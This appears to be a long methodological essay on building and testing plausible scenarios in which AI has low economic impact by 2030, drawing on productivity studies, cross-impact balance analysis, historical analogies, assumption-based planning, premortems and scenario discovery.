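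Reliability differs from average ability. An average success rate, such as the 50% behind METR's time horizons, does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. If it fails at random, someone has to check all its work. Narayanan's team measured how consistent agents were, how well they tolerated small changes, whether they recognized their own errors, and how much damage their failures did. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Unreliability is the limit on AI's impact most likely to weaken through technical progress alone, so a scenario in which AI keeps improving should not depend on it entirely.

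Public opposition limits AI's impact mainly by strengthening the other constraints. Angry voters elect politicians who restrict AI, juries award larger damages, and unions resist new ways of working. Narayanan warned AI researchers that if they accepted the loss of their own work without setting limits, the political backlash would grow. But opposition is hard to sustain in a low-impact scenario, because people have less reason to vote against AI if it takes few jobs. The writer therefore needs another grievance, such as electricity bills, or a public that reacts to harm it fears rather than harm that has happened.

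### More code, few more releases

Software offers the best evidence so far on how AI use turns into output, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from single-line autocomplete to agents that work alone.

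| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3x |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues estimate that this pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, even lower than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. They also found that new apps have become more common in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of them. Either the extra apps are poor or users need time to find them, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

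The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and a release today may contain more than one did in 2022. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so if the industry really produced 30% more, and each release were worth as much as before, the direct gain would be about 0.6% of US output. That gain, from one small industry, would be close to Acemoglu's figure for all of AI over ten years. The larger question is whether the extra software makes other industries more productive, which GitHub data can't show.

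He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied the kind of company that Demirer and colleagues could not observe. In June 2025 a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they each completed per month. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The firm approached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept growing with practice, to about 1.5 times the earlier level under the strictest comparison. The gain was larger in newer projects and almost absent in old code, which fits the idea that existing organisations benefit more slowly.

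The bottleneck moved to code review, where each reviewer's load doubled. Within months, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the firm later reversed stayed flat. The firm thus eased the bottleneck by automating some of the review and checking less, which is evidence against assuming that a human check will limit output for long. However, serious faults may take more than a few months to appear, and the study did not measure sales or what customers got.

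He and colleagues regard the firm as an upper bound, because it paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged experiments. Averages across many programmers using older tools are at the other extreme. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of the Python functions that US programmers produce. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, the same research found a productivity gain of only 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. A scenario writer could use this research to argue either that AI has taken over programming or that it has hardly mattered, depending on which figure they cited.

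### Jobs

Employment figures show a similar gap between announcements and effects. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI they were already using. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that report mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers in these reports. Companies may have reasons not to name AI as a cause, and AI probably reduces hiring before it causes layoffs. Economists at the US Federal Reserve found that software engineering jobs were still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they would have without AI.

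Call centres are a harder test, since chatbots do much the same work as the staff. Suppose call-centre jobs fell by 5% over three years as chatbots spread. Chatbots could have caused the fall, but so could better websites that answer customers' questions before they call.

Such a fall would also be a poor measure of output, so an observer would have to count calls as well as jobs. If fewer staff handled the same number of calls, output per worker would have risen by about 5%. If chatbots handled many extra calls, the gain would be larger.

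Demand also responds differently to lower costs in software and call centres. When software gets cheaper, people want much more of it, which protects programmers' jobs, but few people will phone their bank more often because the call costs the bank less. Most occupations probably lie somewhere between the two, so it is risky to generalise from either, and steady employment among programmers is weak evidence that clerks are safe.

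Hours of use are more informative than numbers of users about AI's effect on the whole economy. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an early estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Even if AI had doubled what people got done in those hours, total output would have risen by at most 3.5%. A writer could multiply a current figure for hours by the measured gain per hour to get a rough ceiling on what people's direct use of AI adds. This ceiling would leave out agents that work unattended, which are a growing part of AI use.

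It would also miss benefits that output statistics hardly record. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) raises the possibility that AI-assisted research could give people alive today decades more of healthy life, and that this might matter more than any effect on growth. A scenario with flat productivity could still include a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which few patients would consider low impact.

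## Checking that the parts of a scenario fit together

A scenario can be unreasonable even if each of its claims is reasonable on its own. Suppose that AI stops improving in 2027, investors keep spending a trillion dollars a year on it until 2032, and hardly any firm uses it for important work. A reader could accept any one of these claims, but together they require investors to keep funding a product for years after it has stopped improving, even though few firms use it for important work.

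Nobody can compare a scenario for 2032 with the facts yet, so the writer has to check whether its parts agree with one another. In *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, Kosow (2015) describes this consistency as a safeguard against arbitrary scenarios. Consistency is necessary for plausibility but not sufficient, because parts that agree with one another can still rest on a false premise.

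### Grounds for rejecting a combination

Some combinations contradict themselves. AI cannot answer most of a bank's calls without human help if a human approves every answer, and revenue cannot triple while customers buy less at lower prices. The writer can delete such a combination for good, because no evidence could make it possible. Checking the definitions first may show that an apparent contradiction is not a real one. For example, "adoption is low" and "most people use AI every day" can both be true if the use is shallow.

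Other combinations are possible but conflict with what we know about how people and firms behave. The trillion-dollar example is implausible rather than impossible, since a government might pay the bill for military reasons. A writer who rejects a combination as implausible should record the evidence, because new evidence could make the combination plausible.

A combination may also just be unfamiliar, which is a poor reason to reject it. In Take-Off, the fastest of the UK Government Office for Science's scenarios, unemployment rises above recession levels while the economy grows rapidly. That would be very unusual, but it makes sense because machines produce the output and their owners spend the income. The AI of 2026 has solved open problems in mathematics but failed to design useful tests of AI. Someone who went by familiarity in 2020 would probably have rejected that combination.

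### Cross-impact balance

Checking two parts at a time misses indirect effects, where one part undermines another through a third. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balance in 2001 to deal with these effects and published a full description in 2006. Most of the method's users study energy, climate and sustainability, according to ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* at the same university.

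The analysts list the factors that matter and the possible states of each. For every state, they ask whether it directly promotes or hinders each state of every other factor, and they score the influence from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). A scenario combines one state from each factor. To test it, the analysts add up the scores that its chosen states give each possible state. The scenario is consistent if every chosen state has a total at least as high as any other state of the same factor.

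In symbols, let C_ij(k, l) be the score that state k of factor i gives to state l of factor j, and let z_i be the state that the scenario chooses for factor i. The total for state l of factor j is

θ_j(l) = Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l), summed over all factors i other than j

and the scenario is consistent if θ_j(z_j) ≥ θ_j(l) for every factor j and every state l.

Weimer-Jehle explains in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) that only the differences between rival states' scores matter, so adding the same number to all of those scores changes nothing. He recommends scores that sum to zero across the rival states, since whatever promotes one state holds back the others.

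The rule can eliminate almost all combinations. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people each agree with a statement, disagree with it or have no opinion, which makes 243 combinations. After he scores how much each person listens to the others, only two combinations are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion although neither influences the other directly, so checking that pair alone would not have revealed a connection.

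### A worked example

The invented scores below cover three factors with two states each. A factor's two states always get opposite scores, so "stalls +2" also means "continues −2".

| Influence of | On progress | On investment | On adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | – | falls +2 | shallow +1 |
| Continued progress | – | high +2 | deep +1 |
| Falling investment | stalls +2 | – | shallow +1 |
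| High investment | continues +1 | – | deep +1 |
| Shallow adoption | 0 | falls +2 | – |
| Deep adoption | continues +1 | high +2 | – |

The scenario with stalled progress, falling investment and shallow adoption is consistent because each of its states scores higher than the rival state. Stalled progress scores +2, with +2 from falling investment and 0 from shallow adoption. Falling investment scores +4, with +2 from each of the other two states. Shallow adoption scores +2, with +1 from each of the other two. Their rival states score −2, −4 and −2, respectively.

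The next table gives the total for each chosen state. With mirrored scores, a scenario passes if none of its totals is negative.

| Scenario | Progress | Investment | Adoption | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled, falling, shallow | +2 | +4 | +2 | Yes |
| Stalled, high, shallow | −1 | −4 | 0 | No |
| Continued, high, deep | +2 | +4 | +2 | Yes |
| Continued, high, shallow | +1 | 0 | −2 | No |
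| Continued, high, shallow, with strong barriers | +1 | 0 | +1 | Yes, but tied |

If progress stalls and adoption is shallow, investment cannot stay high, because both push it down. The four combinations that the table leaves out are also inconsistent, so these scores allow only two scenarios, a boom and a bust.

The fourth row is the future in which AI keeps improving but few people use it for important work. It fails the consistency check because progress and investment both push adoption deeper. If laws, liability and slow-moving organisations add 3 points to the score for shallow adoption and subtract 3 from the score for deep adoption, shallow adoption rises from −2 to +1 and the scenario becomes consistent. The boom scenario becomes inconsistent because deep adoption drops from +2 to −1. Barriers worth 1 point would not be enough to change either result, and at 2 points both scenarios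 would pass with a tie.

Investment is still tied at zero, because continued progress attracts investors exactly as strongly as shallow adoption puts them off. Weimer-Jehle calls such a scenario marginally consistent. If investors did pull out, progress would stall and the scenario would turn into the bust. A writer who wants capable but little-used AI in 2030 therefore has to explain who keeps funding it, perhaps governments or companies with large profits from other products.

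An inconsistent combination can still exist for a while. The fourth row resembles 2026, when AI is improving quickly and investment is enormous, but most UK firms do not use AI. Kosow notes that some researchers criticise requiring consistency for this reason, arguing that inconsistencies point to change. Weimer-Jehle's method can suggest where the change leads by switching each failing state to its highest-scoring alternative and repeating until nothing fails. Starting from the fourth row, this leads to the boom unless barriers prevent it.

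### How much depends on the scores

The most doubtful score in the example is probably the +2 from falling investment to stalled progress. Even if spending on AI halved, compute would keep growing, and AI now does part of the research. A judge might lower the score to +1 and add 2 points to continued progress for AI's own contribution. A stall would then score −1, and the bust, which is a plateau scenario, would no longer be consistent. A failure of adoption would become consistent instead, with continued progress, falling investment and shallow adoption, though with ties on both investment and adoption.

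Analysts can measure this sensitivity by changing the scores at random. If each score in the example, including the barriers' +3, changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a point, the bust remains consistent in more than 99% of trials and the tied scenario in only about 40%.

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, ran a much larger test of this kind on Germany's energy transition. They used 15 factors with three states each, which requires 1,890 scores. A language model played five experts who argued about each score and stated how confident they were. They then ran the analysis 10,000 times, varying the scores each time with a standard deviation of 0.2 points for the most confident judgements and 1.5 for the least. This is a good way to find fragile scenarios, but it cannot correct a mistake that all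 the experts share, which is a high risk when a single model plays the whole panel.

Human panels have a similar problem if they have to agree on one number. If one judge gives +3 and another gives −3, the average is 0, which neither believes. It is better to run the check separately for each judge and see which scenarios pass under both views.

The best-known test of the method used the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. Schweizer and Kriegler reconstructed the storylines' assumptions about how their factors influence one another. According to Kosow, they found that the storylines varied widely in consistency and that several fully consistent scenarios were missing. This is evidence that experts who write by intuition can overlook futures that fit their own assumptions. It does not show that consistent scenarios are more likely to come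 true, and it depends on the reconstructed scores being right.

*Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of cross-impact analysis without probabilities are problematic for assessing risk, because a cautious estimate may be too high but must not be too low. An analyst who deletes all inconsistent scenarios treats their probability as zero, so the risk estimate will be too low if any of them are dangerous.

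### Slow Burn

The Government Office for Science did not score its scenarios in this way, but an annex describes how its six uncertainties relate to one another. These descriptions allow a rough check of Slow Burn, though they need some interpretation because they mix causes with effects. For example, the office lists a cause under "lower security" (open access to models, which makes misuse easier) but an effect under "higher security" (higher adoption).

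| Part of Slow Burn | Links that support it | Links that oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak capability | Almost none | Almost none |
| Good security | Weak capability | None that are strong |
| Low adoption | Weak capability | Good security, affordable access |
| Low labour displacement | Weak capability, low adoption | Good security |

The other uncertainties barely explain weak capability, so the case for it has to rest on outside factors, in this case shortages of compute and data. If each link counts for one point, low labour displacement passes the check with two links for it and one against, but low adoption fails with one for and two against.

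If weak capability counted for three points, low adoption would pass clearly. That score would fit the office's admitted assumption that capability drives adoption, but it is hard to defend because AI in Slow Burn can write nearly all code.

Open Frontier provides another test because it has the same capability score as Slow Burn. Its access score is two points higher and its security score is two points lower, so the differences cancel out if the two are weighted equally. Yet its adoption score is two points higher. Either access affects adoption much more than security does, or something else is holding adoption down in Slow Burn.

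The narrative suggests the second explanation. It mentions legal liability, public opposition and organisations that adapt slowly, which the office treats as part of adoption rather than as separate influences. These barriers make Slow Burn believable, much as the extra 3 points did in the worked example. But if they can hold back AI that writes nearly all code, they might also hold back more capable AI, and the UK set has no scenario in which that happens.

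### Checking the timing

Cross-impact balance in its basic form does not represent time. Its scores may show that stalled progress, falling investment and shallow adoption support one another, but not which came first or how long the change took. The writer has to check that each cause comes before its effect and has enough time to produce it.

In Slow Burn, a market correction happens in 2028 and progress slows after that year. The slowdown cannot have caused the correction unless investors saw it coming, and the narrative gives no other clear cause. The cause is clearer in Open Frontier, where businesses move to cheaper open-weight models in 2028, which lowers the value of the leading developers and sets off the correction.

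The correction would not cause an immediate shortage of compute either. A very large data centre takes one to three years to build, so projects cancelled in 2028 would mostly have opened between 2029 and 2031. The recovery also looks fast, since it is mostly complete by 2030 despite slow progress, limited use and strong price competition. In the worked example, nothing within the bust causes investment to rise again, so a recovery needs an outside cause, such as profitable new products built on existing models.

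Some researchers have added time to the method. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) proposes one way to do this, and Ross and Ross apply the scores every five years from 2025 to 2050, carrying each period's result into the next. Five-year steps are too coarse for an AI scenario that ends in 2030, and dates can still conflict. Ross and Ross's summary of their chosen pathway puts the decisive shift in 2035, but in their account of the numbers, emissions stay flat through 2040. They warn that scenarios can pass the method's test and still not make a coherent story.

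### Adding up money, power and chips

Some apparent contradictions disappear once the writer checks what each number measures. In Slow Burn, only a small proportion of firms have successfully integrated AI, yet many office workers manage several AI agents. Both can be true if the firms that have integrated AI are large. For example, 5% of firms could change a great deal of office work if they employed 40% of office workers.

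Two other claims in Slow Burn are harder to reconcile, that a shortage of compute slows progress and that compute does not limit adoption. Both can be true because training a new model takes a huge number of chips at once, while firms can run existing models on far fewer. However, if firms use AI lightly, developers could move their spare chips to training. The scenario therefore holds together only if the shortage is too large for this to fix, or if developers cannot afford to run the chips they have.

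The Centre for Future Generations estimated the compute used in each year's largest training run, including runs for unreleased models. For Plateau, it assumed that this compute grows 2.5x a year at first and more slowly later, partly because spending slows. But in the story, FrontierAI's last big training run uses five times as much compute as any public model so far. The two figures are consistent only if the largest public model used no more than half as much compute as the largest private one.

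A simple calculation can also reveal an event that the writer left out. In an invented scenario for 2027 to 2030, companies spend $1 trillion a year on AI, revenue from AI reaches $300 billion in 2030, and AI data centres add 30 gigawatts of power capacity over the four years. Assume each gigawatt costs $40 billion, including the chips, and the equipment lasts six years.

| Quantity | As written | With spending cut to fit the power |
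|---|---|---|
| Spending per year | $1 trillion | $300 billion |
| Spending over four years | $4 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Power capacity this would buy | 100 gigawatts | 30 gigawatts |
| Equipment wearing out per year by 2030 | $670 billion | $200 billion |
| Revenue in 2030 | $300 billion | $300 billion |

In the original scenario, the companies pay for more than three times the capacity they get, and their equipment loses more than twice as much value each year as they earn in revenue. Cutting spending to $300 billion a year fixes both problems. But companies were on course to spend about $1 trillion in 2026, so the corrected scenario includes a 70% fall in investment that was missing from the original.

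The writer then has to work out the consequences. Chipmakers lose most of their AI sales, because those sales depended on the companies' spending, and lenders who expected the boom to continue may not get all their money back. If the scenario also includes a plateau, the plateau probably needs another cause, because even a crash of this size would not stop compute from growing.

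## Testing plausibility with history and attacks on assumptions

In 1960 someone could have written an internally consistent scenario in which most American families commuted by helicopter by 1980. Factories would make cheap helicopters, suburbs would add landing pads, and wages would rise fast enough to pay for the fuel. The scenario would have been implausible because helicopters are hard to fly and cost far more to maintain than cars, which only evidence from outside the scenario would have revealed.

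### Why detail persuades

Adding an event to a scenario can never make the whole scenario more likely, because every event in it has to happen. Yet people often judge the more detailed scenario to be more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and its average estimate was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations, and its average estimate was 0.47%.

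Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group in the experiment saw only one version, so nobody could have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". In a similar test, 245 students gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood drowning more than 1,000 people in North America, and 3.1% to an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

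The added event seems to make the scenario more convincing because it supplies a cause. People can judge how likely a suspension would be after an invasion more easily than how likely it is that both would happen. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the first probability, which is higher, raises people's estimate of the second. In another of their experiments, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than simply to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made this error when the man over 55 was a different man, whose age could not explain the heart attack.

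"Growth stays low until 2032" is therefore at least as likely as "a blockade halts chip exports, developers cancel their training runs, and growth stays low until 2032", but many readers will find the second more believable. Checking for consistency may make this worse, because it removes clashes that might have made readers doubt the story. Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer errors when the two parts of a description clashed, as with a man who is bored by music and plays jazz as a hobby.

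The same bias can make low impact seem less likely than it is. A chain of individually likely steps seems more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. AI could have little effect because of a plateau, a ban, a crash or many small delays, and no single story covers them all. A smooth account of AI transforming the economy may therefore seem more likely even when it isn't. It helps to reduce both scenarios to their outcomes before comparing their probabilities.

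### Choosing historical comparisons

People tend to choose historical comparisons for how they turned out, citing supersonic airliners if they expect little from AI and electricity if they expect a transformation. To avoid this, the writer can set a selection rule before looking up outcomes, such as "every technology since 1870 on which businesses spent at least 0.5% of national output in some year". This rule leaves out inventions that failed early, which suits AI because it has already passed that stage. The writer could instead use every technology that newspapers called revolutionary in 1955, including those now forgotten.

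The rule should also define success and set the starting point for measuring time. Ideally, someone with no stake in the scenario then looks up what happened.

The six cases below are famous because of how they ended, so they cannot show how often technologies disappoint. But the writer can still ask whether the causes of those outcomes are also at work in AI.

### Technologies that levelled off

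Hobbs and colleagues compare Progress Stalls to the speed of airliners, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. Concorde carried passengers at twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel that only two airlines bought it. Faster passenger flight was therefore possible, but physics made it very expensive. Nobody has found a comparable barrier for AI. The comparison also gives little support for expecting AI to have a low impact, because the number of air passengers grew from about 100 million a year in 1960 to more than 4 billion in 2019, even though planes were no faster.

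Hobbs and colleagues chose antibiotics as the historical comparison for the Progress Slows scenario. Researchers discovered many antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s, but then new ones became hard to find with existing methods. AI researchers face falling returns too, but from 2012 to 2023 they still found improvements fast enough to halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Developers have also changed methods when one ran into trouble, as when they turned to training on checkable tasks. Anyone who relies on the comparison has to explain why developers would find no further method, even with AI helping them search.

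Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. Building costs rose in many countries, regulators demanded more safety features, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned much of the public against it. Yet by 1990 France got about three-quarters of its electricity from much the same technology, so politics mattered a great deal. It could matter as much for AI, especially after a serious accident. But a power company needs years to build a reactor, while a firm can start using an existing AI model in a day. Blocking a data centre also does not stop local firms from using AI that runs elsewhere.

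AI itself has had "winters", in the mid-1970s and again from the late 1980s. Governments and companies cut funding after programs that worked on small problems failed on larger ones, and after expert systems, which applied rules collected from specialists, proved expensive to maintain. Similar technical failures are hard to find in the AI of 2026, which solves problems that defeated the best mathematicians. AI still depends on patient funders, since the largest technology companies were on course to spend more than they earn. But AI developers now have far more paying customers, so a scenario with an investment crash is easier to defend than one with a winter like the earlier two.

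### Technologies that paid off late

The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity did not bring a surge in American factory productivity until the 1920s. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Many owners waited for their old buildings and engines to wear out before making this change.

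Old habits slow the adoption of AI in the same way, but old buildings mostly aren't an obstacle. An insurance company can reorganise its claims department without a new office, so forty years is probably too long a delay for office work.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth then roughly doubled for about a decade from the mid-1990s. The delay was partly because computers had long been a small part of firms' equipment, so even excellent returns on them added little to overall productivity. This applies less to AI, on which companies already spend almost 1% of world output. Firms also needed networks and new ways of working before computers made them more productive, and a similar delay could apply to AI.

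The length of the delay depends on when we start counting. Companies could buy computers from 1951, 44 years before the productivity surge, but IBM's personal computer appeared only 14 years before it. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the same delays would put AI's productivity surge in 2066 or 2036. Both dates are compatible with low impact in 2030, but only 2066 is compatible with low impact in 2045. These two histories are good support for a scenario that ends in 2030, although AI has reached its users much faster than either technology did.

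### Attacking the assumptions

Historical comparisons test the general course of a scenario. A writer can test its individual premises with assumption-based planning, which RAND analysts developed for the US Army. The Army was planning its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which works badly when the future is very uncertain.

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts from an existing plan and lists the claims about the future on which it rests. An assumption is important if its failure would significantly change the plan. Dewar's 2002 book of the same name calls such assumptions "load-bearing". An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible change within the planning period would violate it, even if nobody predicts that change. Planners then choose signposts to watch, act to protect the vulnerable assumptions, and prepare for their failure.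 Testing a scenario takes only the first two steps, identifying the important assumptions and the vulnerable ones. An assumption is load-bearing for a scenario if its failure would change the outcome.

Interchangeable causes are usually not load-bearing. In Progress Stalls, the plateau could come from weaker returns to training, from shortages of data and compute, or from a fall in investment, so disproving one of these still leaves the others as possible causes. But if the limits are technical, the scenario also rests on the load-bearing assumption that developers will find no way around them for five years. Hobbs and colleagues themselves consider some useful algorithmic advances likely by 2030, and they add that larger models would probably bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing.

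The test for the British low-adoption scenario is fuller. The scenario fails if more than a third of firms report using AI at the end of 2030, or if yearly productivity growth in 2028–2030 exceeds its baseline by more than 0.2 percentage points.

| Assumption | What changes if it fails | What could break it by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms use AI only if they decide to | More than a third of firms report using AI | Suppliers switch on AI features in accounting and office software that firms already have |
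| Small firms lack staff who can set AI up | More than a third of firms report using AI | AI agents do the setting up |
| Firms remain liable for AI's mistakes, so people keep checking its work | Growth rises | Insurers or AI suppliers accept the liability |
| Heavy users of AI take little business from other firms | Growth rises | New firms built around AI undercut established ones |
| The government does not push firms to use AI | Both adoption and growth could rise | The government elected by August 2029 subsidises AI or requires it for dealing with the tax office |
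| AI keeps improving without much British demand | AI is less capable than the scenario states | Demand collapses abroad |

The first assumption is the most vulnerable, since a few software suppliers could make it false with an update, and the writer may never have noticed assuming it. The second conflicts with the scenario's premise that AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, because such AI can probably install and configure software for a small firm.

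The assumption about competition looks safer, because four years is a short time for new firms to win customers in most industries. But a few large firms could raise growth without other firms losing business. If firms that produce a tenth of British output raised output per hour by an extra 10% over three years, national growth would be about 0.3 percentage points a year higher. That would push growth past the threshold without any change in the share of firms using AI.

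The scenario holds up with two changes. The writer can count only firms that let AI complete work without review, so that a software update no longer determines the result. The writer can also raise the growth threshold to 0.5 points, which would still be well below the growth rates of the early 2000s.

Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and propose judging it by whether planners find it useful. That is weak evidence, because people can find an exercise useful without making better plans. The best argument for the method here is that using it exposed faults that anyone can check.

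### Premortems and the 30% figure

A list of assumptions leaves out any that nobody thought of, and a premortem can help find them. In this exercise, the leader asks a group to imagine that a project has failed spectacularly and to explain why. The members write down their reasons separately, then take turns reading one aloud until they have shared them all.

For the British scenario, the leader might announce that it is 2031, half of all firms use AI and growth has surged. Somebody might answer that a recession in 2028 forced firms to cut costs and that AI was the quickest way to do it. The scenario assumes that firms are under no great pressure to change, but the table above has no row for that assumption.

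The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007 with *Performing a Project Premortem* in Harvard Business Review. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons" for future outcomes by 30%, and credited a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to Collins in *The premortem*, however, people in that experiment who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess how good the reasons were, so the experiment does not support the often repeated claim about correctness.

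Better evidence on quality came in 2016, when Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams had 45 minutes to find risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Experts then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. According to Collins, the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the serious problems that planners had missed in the real project on which the exercise was based. However, the study tested only one project, and an engineering project is far simpler than an economy.

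Most other experiments measured confidence. Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for a flu epidemic, and the premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing arguments for and against the plan did. Confidence also rebounded most in the premortem group after the students thought of solutions. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found that 53 students lost more confidence in a plan after imagining its failure than after imagining its success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly, so a scenario writer can probably try a premortem alone.

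Lower confidence does not always lead people to act. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their confidence, but participants blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and did no more to improve their results. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) follows ten teams that listed an average of 17.8 reasons why their computer games might fail. Excessive complexity was a common reason, yet few teams simplified their designs.

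Scenario writers could make the same excuse by blaming an imagined failure on "an unforeseeable breakthrough" when they had in fact set the baseline too low. The leader can guard against this by asking the writers for at least one reason for the failure that they could have discovered in advance.

Someone who expects large effects can reverse the exercise by imagining that AI hardly mattered and explaining why. Barak, who helped to name AI-Fizzle, does something similar for disaster in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He imagines that AI has turned out very badly and sorts the possible explanations into families, including misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. He guesses that the most likely explanation is a "hot mess" of many causes with no single culprit. Disappointment could well happen the same way, through dozens of unremarkable delays.

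### Whether writing scenarios makes people overconfident

Reducing confidence helps only people who are overconfident, but many forecasters are. For *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (2025), Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher collected sales forecasts from more than 6,000 American firms over five years. The forecasts were biased and stated too precisely, particularly at smaller firms. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence.

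Writing a single scenario tends to make its outcome seem more likely. In many experiments, people rated a hypothetical outcome as more likely after imagining or explaining it. The effect may be stronger when people are given an explanation than when they invent one, which would be a concern for scenarios that governments publish. Explaining a different outcome can reduce the bias, provided people find that outcome easy to imagine.

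A team should therefore write a low-impact scenario alongside at least one in which AI has large effects, and give both the same amount of detail. Half the members could write the low-impact scenario first and the other half write it last, with everyone estimating the chance of low impact before, between and after writing the scenarios. If each half's estimates move towards whichever scenario it has just written, the shift comes from the writing rather than from new evidence.

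## Searching a model for the conditions that produce low impact

Analysts with a quantitative model can start from the outcome, whereas a storyteller has to think of the causes first and work out where they lead. The analysts run the model thousands of times with different inputs, mark every run that ends in low impact, and look for what those runs have in common. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described this method, called scenario discovery, in a 2010 paper. They wanted to find out when a policy would fail, and Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, treats scenarios as states of the world in which a policy performs poorly. To look for low-impact scenarios, an analyst marks the low-impact runs instead of the policy failures.

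Most scenario teams, including the one at the Centre for Future Generations, cut a long list of uncertainties down to a few before they examine any outcomes. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) argues that this loses interesting combinations. In scenario discovery, analysts keep every input until the model runs show which ones matter. People with opposing views of AI also don't have to agree on which future is most likely, as long as they accept the model and input ranges wide enough to include both views.

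### Trimming a box

The analysts first choose a range for each input and run the model at points spread evenly across those ranges. They set a threshold for low impact and mark the runs that meet it. Then they look for a "box", a set of limits on the inputs within which low-impact runs are concentrated. One box might be "compute grows by less than 2x a year and AI can do less than a fifth of all tasks".

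Analysts usually find the box with the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. The program starts with a box that contains all the runs. For each input, it tests removing a thin slice of runs from the top or bottom of the range. It makes the cut that most raises the share of low-impact runs in the box, then repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because each slice is thin, perhaps 10% of the remaining runs, so one poor cut does little damage.

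Trimming eventually removes too many of the runs that the analysts want to explain. They therefore look back over the whole series of boxes and choose one, using two measures:

coverage = low-impact runs in the box ÷ all low-impact runs

density = low-impact runs in the box ÷ all runs in the box

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 runs are low-impact. The table shows four boxes from an invented series.

| Box | Runs | Low-impact runs | Coverage | Density |
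|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Early | 400 | 190 | 95% | 48% |
| Chosen | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Late | 80 | 78 | 39% | 98% |

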